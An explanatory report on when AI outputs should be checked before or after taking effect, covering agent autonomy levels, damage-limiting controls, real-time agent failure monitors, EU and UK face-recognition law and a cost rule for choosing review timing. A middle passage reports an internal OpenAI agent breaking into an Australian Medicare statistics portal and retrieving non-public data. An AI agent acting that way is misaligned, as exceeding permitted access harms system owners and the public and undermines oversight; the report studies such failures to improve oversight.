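| Level | Rule for the action | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | The agent acts, and the software keeps a log | 121 (68%) |
| Notify | The agent acts, and the user has time to revoke the action | 9 (5%) |
| Approve | A person approves the action first | 6 (3%) |
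| Forbid | The agent may not act unless several people authorise it | 41 (23%) |

Bahidika assigned the levels after the event, based on how independently the system had acted and how much harm followed. Every incident with tangible harm went into "forbid" and every incident with negligible harm into "auto", so the same action could fall at either end of the scale depending on luck. The results therefore don't show that about a quarter of AI incidents come from actions that agents should never take, and nobody can use the outcome to choose a level in advance. The sorting also left out reversibility, although Bahidika's framework is based on it.

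Bahidika estimates that the framework would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in 26 of the 41 serious incidents, because those systems had medium or high autonomy. The table places the other 15, which had low autonomy, under "forbid", but the estimate assumes that they would have needed only a notification. It also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out the useful actions that a ban would block. The database covers many kinds of AI besides agents. Pairs of annotators showed moderate to substantial agreement, so the study is better evidence that people can apply such categories fairly consistently than that the categories would prevent harm.

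### Five ways to limit the damage

| Control | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | Storage, and the loss of later work when someone restores one | Effects outside the system, such as sent messages |
| Drafts | A person has to read and finish each one | Mistakes the reader overlooks |
| Delayed sending | Every message arrives late | Mistakes nobody looks for in time |
| Spending limits | Some legitimate purchases fail | Harm that does not cost the user money |
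| Approval for chosen actions | Interruptions and waiting | Actions in the wrong class, and harmful combinations |

Snapshots work well for an agent that works alone on files or a test database, but much less well for a live system with many users. If a company takes a snapshot at midnight and restores it at 4pm, everyone loses the day's work. The company therefore needs either frequent snapshots or a way to reverse only the agent's changes.

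When an agent drafts messages for a person to check and send, the agent still does nearly all the work. This works well for ten important letters a day, but with 500 routine replies, the reviewer will either delay them or stop reading them carefully.

Delayed sending takes less effort than drafts because nobody has to act when the message is right. It works only if someone looks during the delay. If a user checks the outbox every two hours and the software holds each message for 30 minutes, the user can see only about a quarter of the messages before they go. A longer delay would let the user catch more mistakes but would make the agent useless for urgent messages.

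Software can easily enforce spending limits without anyone watching. A limit on each payment should come with a limit on the total, for the reason the $49 refunds illustrate. But an agent can reach the total limit halfway through a task, leaving the user with a paid flight and no hotel. Bahidika's "action budgets" extend the idea to the number of tool calls, the time an agent runs and the changes it makes, which would also limit some harm that involves no spending.

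Requiring approval only for chosen actions can protect against almost any single irreversible act, as long as the software classifies the act correctly. In Waghmare and Sufi's recordings, their rule would have required approval for about 22% of the tool calls in normal sessions. That is far fewer requests than asking before every call, but nearly the same number as asking before every change. Since people check less carefully as requests pile up, a company might do better to use snapshots and limits for most changes and require approval only for messages, payments and permanent deletions.

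A stop button is a useful addition to all five. Like a trading kill switch, it prevents the next action but does not undo earlier ones.

### The Medicare portal breach, June 2026

Controls on individual actions will miss some failures, so it matters how quickly someone discovers them. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The timeline below comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages that the government released to parliament.

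| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
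| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was slightly more cautious, saying "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

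The delay created a separate risk, because staff did not know about the weakness and could not fix it. It was still there 88 days after the breach, and someone with worse intentions could have used it in the meantime.

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The dates support the complaint. Of the 92 days, 83 passed at OpenAI, including at least 29 after its security team had recorded the incident. The other nine passed inside the government, where the email at first went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days, but not the next 29, because OpenAI already knew about the incident by then.

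The breach's political consequences were larger than its direct ones. It led the government to set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

### The case for detecting failures in real time

OpenAI found the breach through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Partnership on AI had argued in September 2025 that such reviews come too late for many agents, because the agent's own actions cause the damage. It therefore favours monitors that can halt an agent during a task. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions would need more monitoring than one that follows a fixed procedure.

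Partnership on AI lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. That is a sensible starting assumption, though the Replit case shows that a deletion can be reversed if a copy exists.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) found that having a second model judge every step costs more than running the agent. The paper instead uses simple monitors that take microseconds per step and look for unusual patterns, such as loops and repeated tool errors. These detected 71% of failures with a false alarm rate of 5%.

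If 50 of every 1,000 sessions fail and the 5% false alarm rate applies to the healthy ones, the monitors would catch about 36 failures and raise about 48 false alarms. A false alarm that pauses an agent for a minute is a minor problem if the monitors also stop wrong payments, but a more serious one if the agent is halfway through updating a live system. The tests used mostly small models, so the results may not apply to the most capable agents. An email sent to the wrong person may also produce no unusual pattern for the monitors to detect.

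A monitor can prevent an action only if it raises the alarm before the action happens. An alarm that comes one second after an agent has sent a confidential file can prevent only later disclosures. For actions like this, the monitor has to check the call before the harness runs it, or the harness has to delay the action until the check is complete.

Monitoring also depends on good records, and a later Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that the software used to build agents does not consistently produce the records companies need. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources on agents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring records, six clearly described where checkpoints came, and only two clearly described recovery. Developers may have recovery systems that they do not describe publicly, but a customer choosing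 an agent would have trouble finding out.

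## Where the law separates live from retrospective use

The harm from a wrong output depends largely on when someone checks it and what they can still undo. The EU's AI Act treats live and retrospective face recognition differently, but it distinguishes them by the delay between capturing a face and identifying it. Britain has no law specifically on police face recognition, and its two leading court rulings on the technology both concern live cameras.

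### "Real-time" and "post" identification

The AI Act regulates "remote biometric identification", which means identifying people by comparing their biometric data with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Unlocking a phone with your face does not count, because the phone only confirms that you are who you claim to be.

The European Commission's *Recital 17*, part of the Act's explanatory text, distinguishes "real-time" systems from "post" systems. A "real-time" system captures, compares and identifies instantly, almost instantly or "without a significant delay". A "post" system uses material a camera has already recorded and compares it only after a significant delay. Police cannot avoid the stricter real-time rules by adding a minor delay. If software held every frame for two minutes before comparing it with a watchlist, the system would still be real-time.

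The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera captured them. The Act does not define a significant delay in minutes, so the same delay can be significant in one place but not in another. Twenty minutes is probably significant at the entrance to a railway station, where most people will have caught a train, but not in a stadium halfway through a match.

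This test does not depend on what happens after identification. A system that identified people instantly would be real-time under the Act even if nobody could see the matches until a review the next morning. If officers searched last week's footage and arrested somebody five minutes after a match appeared, the search would still be "post".

The phone app that British police use is also hard to classify here. The search is immediate, but the definition excludes searches in which the person takes an active part. Someone who agrees to face an officer's phone arguably does so, unlike someone whom an officer photographs from across the street.

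### The ban on live police use and the rules for later searches

The Act bans the police from using real-time identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets them out:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
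- finding or identifying a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

There are 16 listed crimes. They include murder, rape and armed robbery, but not burglary.

An EU country has to pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions, and that law can allow only some of them. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Unless there is a terrorist threat, they can use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. London's deployments, which compare everyone in a shopping street with about 17,000 watchlist images, would be very hard to fit within these limits.

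The Act allows later searches but classes the systems as high-risk, which brings a different set of duties.

| | Live police use in public places | Later police searches |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The Act bans it, with three exceptions | The Act allows it, with conditions |
| Who approves it | A court or independent authority, before each use | A court or administrative authority, before the search or within 48 hours |
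| Exceptions to approval | In an emergency, police can start first but must ask within 24 hours | Police need no approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time |
| Checking a match | Two competent people must confirm it separately before anyone acts | The same |
| Decisions based only on the system's output | Not allowed if they have an adverse legal effect | The same |

The exception for first identifications is broad. It covers searches based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence, such as footage of the crime. The search that produced Alvi Choudhury's name was for an unknown suspect in burglary footage, so a police force in the EU could run it without asking a court for permission.

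The approval rule does apply when police already have a suspect and want to find that person in stored footage. It therefore gives some protection against tracking known people, but little against the mistake that led to Choudhury's arrest.

Protection against that mistake depends mainly on the two-person check. Requiring separate confirmation is sensible because people are more likely to accept a match if they know somebody else has. However, EU countries can exempt their police from the check if they consider it disproportionate. A country could therefore allow a first identification without a court's approval or a second reviewer. The ban on relying solely on the system's output would still apply, but "investigative lead only" policies in the United States had a similar aim and did not prevent several wrongful arrests.

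The rules also start at different times. The ban on live use has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties, which include the 48-hour rule and the two-person check, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year moved them to 2 December 2027. EU law will have banned most live police scanning for 34 months before the Act's main safeguards apply to retrospective searches. Those searches still come under the EU's data protection directive for police, which allows police to use biometric data to identify people only when strictly necessary.

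The ban does not cover businesses acting on their own behalf. A shop that runs live face recognition to catch thieves must instead follow data protection law and, in time, the high-risk rules. Under the AI Act, the ban would not cover a case like that of the midwife wrongly flagged in a British shop unless the shop was acting for the police.

### The dispute over the real-time line

Defenders of the distinction make two main arguments. The first is that live scanning covers everyone who walks past, nearly all of whom the police have no reason to suspect. The Commission's guidelines warn that a "feeling of constant surveillance" may discourage people from protesting. The second is that live use has immediate effects and leaves little chance to check or correct a match, a concern that the Act's recitals also raise.

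The wrongful arrests in Britain and the United States weaken the argument about checking, because police had weeks or months to check some of the matches that led to them.

The argument about reach is stronger, especially for protests. Police who identify people during a march can stop them from taking part. A search a month later can lead to punishment, but it comes too late to remove anyone from the march. A government that wanted to break up a demonstration would therefore have good reason to prefer live identification.

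Critics such as CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, and EDRi, a network of European rights groups, call the line between live and retrospective use arbitrary because police can use stored footage to search anyone's past movements. A live camera records matches only at the place and time the police choose. A van with one camera operating for six hours produces six hours of footage, while a city that keeps footage from 100 cameras for 30 days gives police 72,000 hours to search for one face, including footage from before they were interested in the person.

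Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) argues that retrospective searches use more data and allow more time to process it, so they may intrude on people's rights at least as much as live scanning.

British police already use retrospective face recognition after public events. *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (Home Office, 2025) attributes 127 arrests after the disorder of summer 2024 to it. Many people will think that a good use of the technology, but the same software would work just as well on footage of a peaceful march.

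In 2025 Hungary passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and to use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. EDRi and other groups argued that this broke the AI Act. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, not one of the serious crimes listed in the Act, so live identification would be unlawful. A slow enough search of photographs would escape the Act's ban on live identification, though it might discourage just as many people from going.

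The word "post" also covers two different kinds of search. One compares an unknown face with photographs of known people, as British police do on the Police National Database. The other looks for a known face in an archive of footage, which can reveal where somebody worships, whom they meet and which doctor they visit. The critics' argument applies mainly to archive searches. Wrongful arrests such as Choudhury's and Lipps's came from searches to identify an unknown person, where the main danger is misidentification.

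Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, argues against a complete ban on live use. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026), Gikay proposes rules that depend on the context and the evidence, with independent approval for specified deployments. An Act of Parliament would set the general rules and main safeguards, and secondary legislation, which ministers can change more quickly, would contain the detail. This would allow a search for an abducted child without treating every deployment alike. But the protection would depend on how strictly ministers wrote the detailed rules.

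The AI Act's ban on live use by police has exceptions, which Verfassungsblog considers too vague. EU countries define crimes such as rape differently, so the same deployment could be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. The public cannot see the part of the EU database where police register their systems, which makes it harder to find out how often police use the exceptions.

The legal distinction between live and retrospective use is a reasonable way to limit mass scanning and immediate police action against a crowd. However, it poorly predicts how much harm a wrong match will do, and it leaves archive searches with weaker controls than their reach justifies.

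### What British courts have decided

The leading British case is *Bridges*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition in Cardiff, once in a shopping street and once near a protest. The court found three failings:

- The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras.
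- Its data protection impact assessment was inadequate.
- It had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The court did not rule that live face recognition was unlawful in itself. It also accepted that scanning Bridges had been proportionate, given the benefits and the small effect on him. Police forces could therefore continue if they wrote better rules and checked their software.

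The Metropolitan Police adopted such rules on 11 September 2024. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch argued that the new policy still left officers too much choice. Police had stopped Thompson after a live camera misidentified him as his brother. The High Court rejected their claim on 21 April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*.

The policy allows live use in three situations: at crime hotspots or places where missing people are likely to be; for protective security, including major events; and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted or missing person will be at a particular place. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise deployments. The court decided that these limits, taken together, were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

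Thompson and Carlo objected that the police could use "operational experience" to choose hotspots. The judges read the phrase as the force's collective experience, used alongside crime data and intelligence, rather than one officer's hunch. They also rejected the argument that the policy let police put cameras wherever there were crowds, because some quiet areas qualify as hotspots and many busy ones do not.

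The ruling leaves much undecided. The claimants accepted that police had the power to use live face recognition. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a claim under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider the effect of their policies on different groups. Arguments about discrimination did not persuade the court that the policy was unlawful. The court did not assess how well the technology works.

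Police stopped Thompson in February 2024, almost seven months before the force adopted the policy. The claim covered only the new policy, so the judgment does not settle whether that stop was lawful. It also does not approve other forces' policies, which may be looser.

Neither *Bridges* nor the 2026 case tested retrospective searches or the phone app. An older case is more relevant to those searches. In 2012, the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's policy on keeping custody photographs of unconvicted people was unlawful. Fourteen years later, the police inspectorate still found wrongly kept images, so a court ruling does not guarantee that police will correct a database.

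### The UK's planned law

The British government plans to replace a patchwork of rules with a specific law. Computer Weekly reported that the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out planned legislation, included this law in a Police Reform Bill. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*, published on 4 November 2026, the Home Office promises specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

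The new body would set standards with ministers, monitor police and seek court injunctions against forces that seriously broke the rules. An injunction could stop a force from using the technology. Police would have to use systems that had passed rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. Separate codes of practice would cover police and businesses.

The plans treat live and retrospective use differently in practice. According to the Home Office, police would have to base their use of face recognition on intelligence and use it only "when officers believe wanted people could be present in an area". That condition suits a street camera but makes little sense for a search of the Police National Database, where it does not matter who is in the area. The main change announced for retrospective searches is the replacement algorithm.

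The condition may not restrict live use much either. Suppose each person on a watchlist has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing a particular camera on a given day. The chance that at least one of them will pass is about 82% with 17,000 people on the list and about 5% with 500. Police with a long enough watchlist could almost always say that a wanted person "could be present", so limiting the size of watchlists might matter more than the wording of the condition.

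The planned watchdog would usually use its power to seek an injunction after something had gone wrong. The AI Act, by contrast, requires outside approval before each live use except in emergencies. The Home Office's announcement included no similar requirement. Liberty, a human rights group that represented Bridges, wants Britain to adopt a model inspired by the AI Act.

Campaigners also want the law to cover more than street cameras. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) addresses live, retrospective and phone-based searches separately, and also covers software said to infer things about people. This is a better starting point than a single test for all face recognition, because a limit on watchlists would not stop an investigator from treating a database match as proof.

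In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomes the plans but lists several missing details, including how police will judge whether a use is necessary and proportionate, which safeguards will be in the Act itself rather than the code, and whether the new body will have enough money and staff. Webster also saw differences between forces at recent live deployments, which is an argument for binding national standards.

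Public support for new rules is hard to measure from the consultation. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Home Office received 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails but did not treat them as representative. The Home Office also used a survey of 3,920 adults designed to represent the population of England and Wales.

### Better compliance for live use

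Audits by the ICO, the data protection regulator, suggest that the new law needs to address retrospective use at least as much as live use. The ICO audited five police forces and published its findings in August 2026. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that compliance with data protection law was higher for live use than for retrospective use. *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* (Local Government Lawyer) reports that the overall findings were mixed.

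One likely reason is that live use has attracted more scrutiny. Since *Bridges*, forces have had to write detailed policies for their cameras and defend them in public. They authorise each deployment separately and often publish the results. A retrospective search happens at a desk, and the public may hear about it only if a case goes wrong.

However, the forces did not all use both kinds of system, so some of the gap may come from differences between forces rather than between live and retrospective use. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) explains that auditors looked at retrospective use in Leicestershire because the force was not using live face recognition at the time.

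Retrospective use can also meet the rules. The ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025) gave the two Welsh forces its "high" assurance rating for retrospective searches and found only limited room for improvement. Losing the *Bridges* case may have led South Wales Police to take more care over all its uses of face recognition, though the audit cannot confirm this.

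Good compliance also does not guarantee accurate matching. Auditors can find that a force has clear policies, trained staff and proper records even if its software misses half the people on the watchlist. Essex Police had paused its live cameras over possible bias and inaccuracy before the ICO audited the force.

The police inspectorate's report of November 2026 provides better evidence about what investigators do with a match. A minister had told the House of Lords in December 2025 that the chief inspector would look at problems with the algorithm, according to Westminster Brief's *Facial Recognition Technology*. The inspectors found problems beyond the software, such as investigators treating a match as evidence. Their findings and the ICO's make it hard to justify lighter oversight of retrospective searches by arguing that police have more time to get them right.

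### When a score becomes the decision

The EU Court of Justice considered a similar problem outside policing in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the agency. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but it gave her only general information and withheld the details of its method as a trade secret.

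The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

The court disagreed and ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have had trouble getting an explanation. The bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say that it had not made the decision.

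An automated decision of this kind is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law with suitable safeguards allows it. The person normally also has a right to human intervention and to contest the decision. A company cannot avoid these duties by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

This test is more useful than a delay for finding out whether prior review is real. If a bank waits a week before refusing a loan but its employee always follows the score, the wait makes no difference. An employee who decides quickly could still be making a human decision if they weigh other evidence and often depart from the score.

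*SCHUFA* does not directly govern police face recognition, because it interprets the GDPR, and criminal investigations come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule on automated decisions. British courts can take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is instead whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in a decision.

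Either test would make it harder to rely on the Home Office's argument that face recognition is not automated decision-making because a person always decides. That argument describes an investigator who finds independent evidence before making an arrest well, but it is much weaker for one who agrees that a suggested face seems similar and asks for nothing else. Neither test sets a number of rejected matches that would prove a review was genuine. If the software is nearly always right, even a careful reviewer will nearly always agree with it.

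## Putting timing into a risk assessment

An organisation that complies with the law still has to decide which outputs to check before they take effect and which to check afterwards. Common risk assessment methods help with parts of that decision, but none of the four in the table requires an estimate of both how long an error will last and how much of the loss is recoverable.

| Method | What it records about delay | What it records about reversal |
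|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis | How likely existing checks are to find a fault and, on some scales, how often they run | Only indirectly, through the severity score |
| ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles | Whether the driver or others at risk can react in time | Nothing about putting harm right after an accident |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Response times, with no set limits | Plans for override and recovery, but not how much anyone can recover |
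| OECD classification of AI systems | How closely a person is involved | Whether users can reverse an output, but not how long that takes |

### What existing methods record

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail. They often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. In Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a detection score of 1 means that current controls are almost certain to find the failure, and 10 means no known control can. A failure that a monitor always finds within five seconds and one that an auditor always finds after three weeks could both score 1.

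Accendo Reliability's *Example of In-service Detection Scale* (2018) comes closer to measuring delay. It gives the best scores to faults that automatic continuous monitoring detects, and an 8 to those that people are most likely to find in unplanned offline inspections. More frequent checks usually shorten exposure time, but the score doesn't give that time. Some FMEA worksheets have a separate column for how long a fault can go unnoticed, which is more useful here.

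Multiplying the scores can also put failures in the wrong order. On the university's scales, a safety failure with scores of 10, 2 and 2 gets 40, while a failure that only annoys customers, with scores of 4, 4 and 3, gets 48. US veterans' hospitals avoid this multiplication by reading a hazard score from a table and assessing detectability with a decision tree, according to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)*.

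*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI by linking each kind of failure to its causes, observable signals and controls. The causes include unclear escalation paths and automation bias as well as bad data. An assessor could add how long each signal takes to appear, such as ten seconds for an error message or two weeks for a customer's complaint.

ISO 26262 deals with delay more directly. Carmakers rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure means how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, which is different from exposure time. Controllability is an estimate of whether "the driver or other persons potentially at risk" could avoid the harm (ISO 26262, quoted in Protean Electric's *Agonising Over ASILS*, 2018). A fault with the worst severity and exposure ratings gets the strictest safety level, D, if people would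 struggle to control it, but only B if nearly every driver could.

The lower rating depends on someone being there to react. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* points out that the analysis assumes a competent human driver, so carmakers cannot reuse it unchanged for a car without one. A company has the same problem if it removes the employee who approves an AI agent's payments. The hazard analysis part of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is due for revision.

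The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is revising it. arc42's *NIST AI RMF* describes it as a process rather than a fixed set of controls. Organisations following it should measure how quickly they respond to failures and plan how to override a system and recover from incidents, but they choose their own targets, so a firm that allows itself a month to respond could still follow the process.

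The OECD classifies AI systems so that policymakers can compare their effects. Slides from OECD (2021) list four levels of autonomy, from a system that only supports a person to one that acts without human involvement. OECD (2022) rates the autonomy of a credit-scoring system as "medium", with a human "on-the-loop", and notes that people cannot opt out. The rating does not show how often bank staff depart from the score.

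### A rule for choosing when to review

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong and L the loss if it is. With no review, the expected loss per action is p × L. Prior review catches a share q of the errors, which leaves p × L × (1 − q). Later review catches a share s and recovers a share r of the loss from each error it catches, which leaves p × L × (1 − s × r). Prior review therefore saves this much more than later review:

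extra saving from prior review = p × L × (q − s × r)

Prior review is worthwhile when the losses it avoids exceed the extra burden it imposes. That burden includes the reviewers' time, the good actions they wrongly reject and the harm done by waiting, minus the burden later review would have imposed.

Suppose 1% of an AI agent's actions are wrong and each error costs $10,000, so the expected loss is $100 per action. Prior review catches 60% of errors, while later review catches 90% because the reviewer can see what happened. The table compares a sent message, for which later review recovers nothing (r = 0), with an edit that staff can almost completely reverse (r = 0.95).

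| Expected loss per action | Sent message | Reversible edit |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $100 | $100 |
| Prior review only | $40 | $40 |
| Later review only | $100 | $14.50 |
| Both | $40 | $5.80 |

For the message, prior review saves $60 more than later review. If a check costs $2 of someone's time, the company should check every message first unless the delay costs more than $58. For the edit, later review saves $25.50 more than prior review, even if prior review is free and instant. Adding prior review to later review would save another $8.70 per edit, so a very quick check might still be worthwhile.

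At these catch rates, the two reviews are equally effective when r is two-thirds (q ÷ s). The share that staff can recover usually falls with time, as other people start to rely on the error, so a plan for later review needs a deadline. If this share starts at 0.95 and halves every day, prior review becomes the better choice once later review takes more than about 12 hours.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formula for how many actions an agent should take without review. If errors do not spread, it gives the same answer as the rule with perfect prior review and no recovery, which is to review everything if the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of review and nothing otherwise. If one unreviewed mistake can lead to others, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the expected harm from each is below the cost of checking it. When the expected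 harm per action is a third of the review cost, the formula gives a review rate of about a fifth, and at 80% of the review cost the rate rises to 92%. The formula treats all actions as interchangeable, but a company that reviews only a fifth should choose the least reversible ones.

### Estimating the numbers

To estimate q, a company can plant known errors among the outputs awaiting approval, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could reasonably be from 39% to 78%, so prior review would save between $39 and $78 per message. The paper also recommends limiting each reviewer's workload. When there is too much to review, the company has to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Otherwise, a catch rate measured on a quiet day will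 be too high for a busy one.

The loss is often harder to estimate, partly because the organisation that pays for the review may not bear it. If a shop skips a $2 check and wrongly accuses a customer, the shop saves the money and the customer suffers the harm. The assessor should therefore count losses to everyone affected. For a wrongful arrest, setting r close to zero is safer than arguing about how much money would make up for a week in jail.

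### Correlated errors and extreme losses

The rule uses averages and works best when errors are independent. The table's figure for using both reviews on an edit assumes that the later reviewer catches 90% of the errors the first reviewer missed. But some errors are hard for any reviewer to catch. If every error the later reviewer misses is also one the first missed, later review catches only 75% of the errors left after the first review, and the expected loss roughly doubles from $5.80 to $11.50.

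One fault can also cause many errors at once. If errors are independent, about ten of every 1,000 actions would be wrong, at a cost of $100,000. If there is a 1% chance that a single fault makes all 1,000 wrong, the average cost is the same, but the company risks losing $10 million. The recoverable share would probably fall too, because staff who can easily reverse one edit may not be able to reverse 1,000 before customers rely on them.

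Attackers can make the averages misleading as well. If they learn which requests reviewers tend to approve without much thought, they will send more of those, so p will rise where q is lowest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore lists exposure to attackers as one of five criteria for deciding how far to automate an action. The others are the severity of a mistake, its reversibility, the time available and whether an independent check exists.

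A company needs a second test for rare but enormous losses. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which deals with agents that act on stored information, allows an action only if its expected loss is acceptable and the chance of a large loss is below a separate cap. Suppose an action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $5 million, and not acting would cost $60. The action passes the first test because its expected loss is only $50. It would fail the second if the company capped the chance of losing more than $1 million at one in a million.

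### The cost of waiting

Prior review delays correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Suppose face recognition on a station camera suggests that a passenger is a man with dementia who has been missing since the morning. An hour of checking would make the police less likely to approach a stranger, but by then the man could be on a train. An officer can ask the passenger his name, which would take a minute or two of a stranger's time if the match was wrong. An arrest based on an equally strong match would need much more checking first, because a mistake would do far more harm.

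The cost of delay can be easier to calculate for fraud. Suppose 30% of a bank's fraud alerts are real, and a thief takes $200 a minute until the bank freezes the account. Waiting 15 minutes for a reviewer then costs an average of $900 per alert. If a needless freeze costs the customer $150, a review that catches 60% of the false alerts before the freeze saves an average of only $63 per alert. The bank should therefore freeze the account immediately and have someone review the case soon afterwards.

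Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied hospital software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 650 cases, the software would have raised an alert before sepsis began, typically by two hours. In about a quarter of those cases, the alert would have come no more than 45 minutes before, so a 45-minute review would have used up all the warning time.

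The time available also varies between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the timing of the software's correct alerts with when clinicians recognised sepsis. The software's median lead was 7.1 hours at one hospital system but 1.4 hours at another, where an hour's review would use up most of it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If an alert is useful for 30 seconds and a proper check takes two minutes, nobody can properly check each action in time. The organisation then has to either let the system act without approval or not automate the action. It can sometimes make acting without approval safer by choosing a milder action. For example, a hospital alert could send a nurse to the bedside while a doctor decides on treatment, and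 a bank could hold a payment for an hour instead of closing the account.

### Four stages of release

An organisation has no reliable values for the rule before it uses a system. It can collect them in stages, starting with those in which errors do the least harm:

1. Tests on stored data. The system processes past cases whose outcomes are known.
2. Silent running. The system processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody who could act on its outputs sees them.
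3. Approval of each action. The outputs can take effect, but only after prior review.
4. Live use within limits. The system acts alone on permitted actions and refers the rest to a person.

Hospital trials show why silent running is worthwhile, though companies may want to skip it because it takes months and produces nothing they can use.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. They measured its AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The model's AUC was 0.90 on stored data but 0.50 in the silent trial. It classed all 523 kidneys as needing surgery, including 387 that did not.

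The infants in the trial were younger than those in the stored data, but adjusting for this barely helped. The main problem was that the stored images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85, and the retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. Clinicians had not seen the predictions, so the fault did not affect anyone's treatment.

Most models lose much less accuracy. *DEPLOYR* reports that the AUC of 12 models for predicting laboratory results was generally several percentage points lower in silent running than on stored data. It recommends basing the final deployment decision on the silent-running results. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found an even smaller fall in AUC for a model that predicts a hospital-acquired infection, from 0.778 on one year's stored data to 0.767 in daily running the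 next year. That difference could be due to chance.

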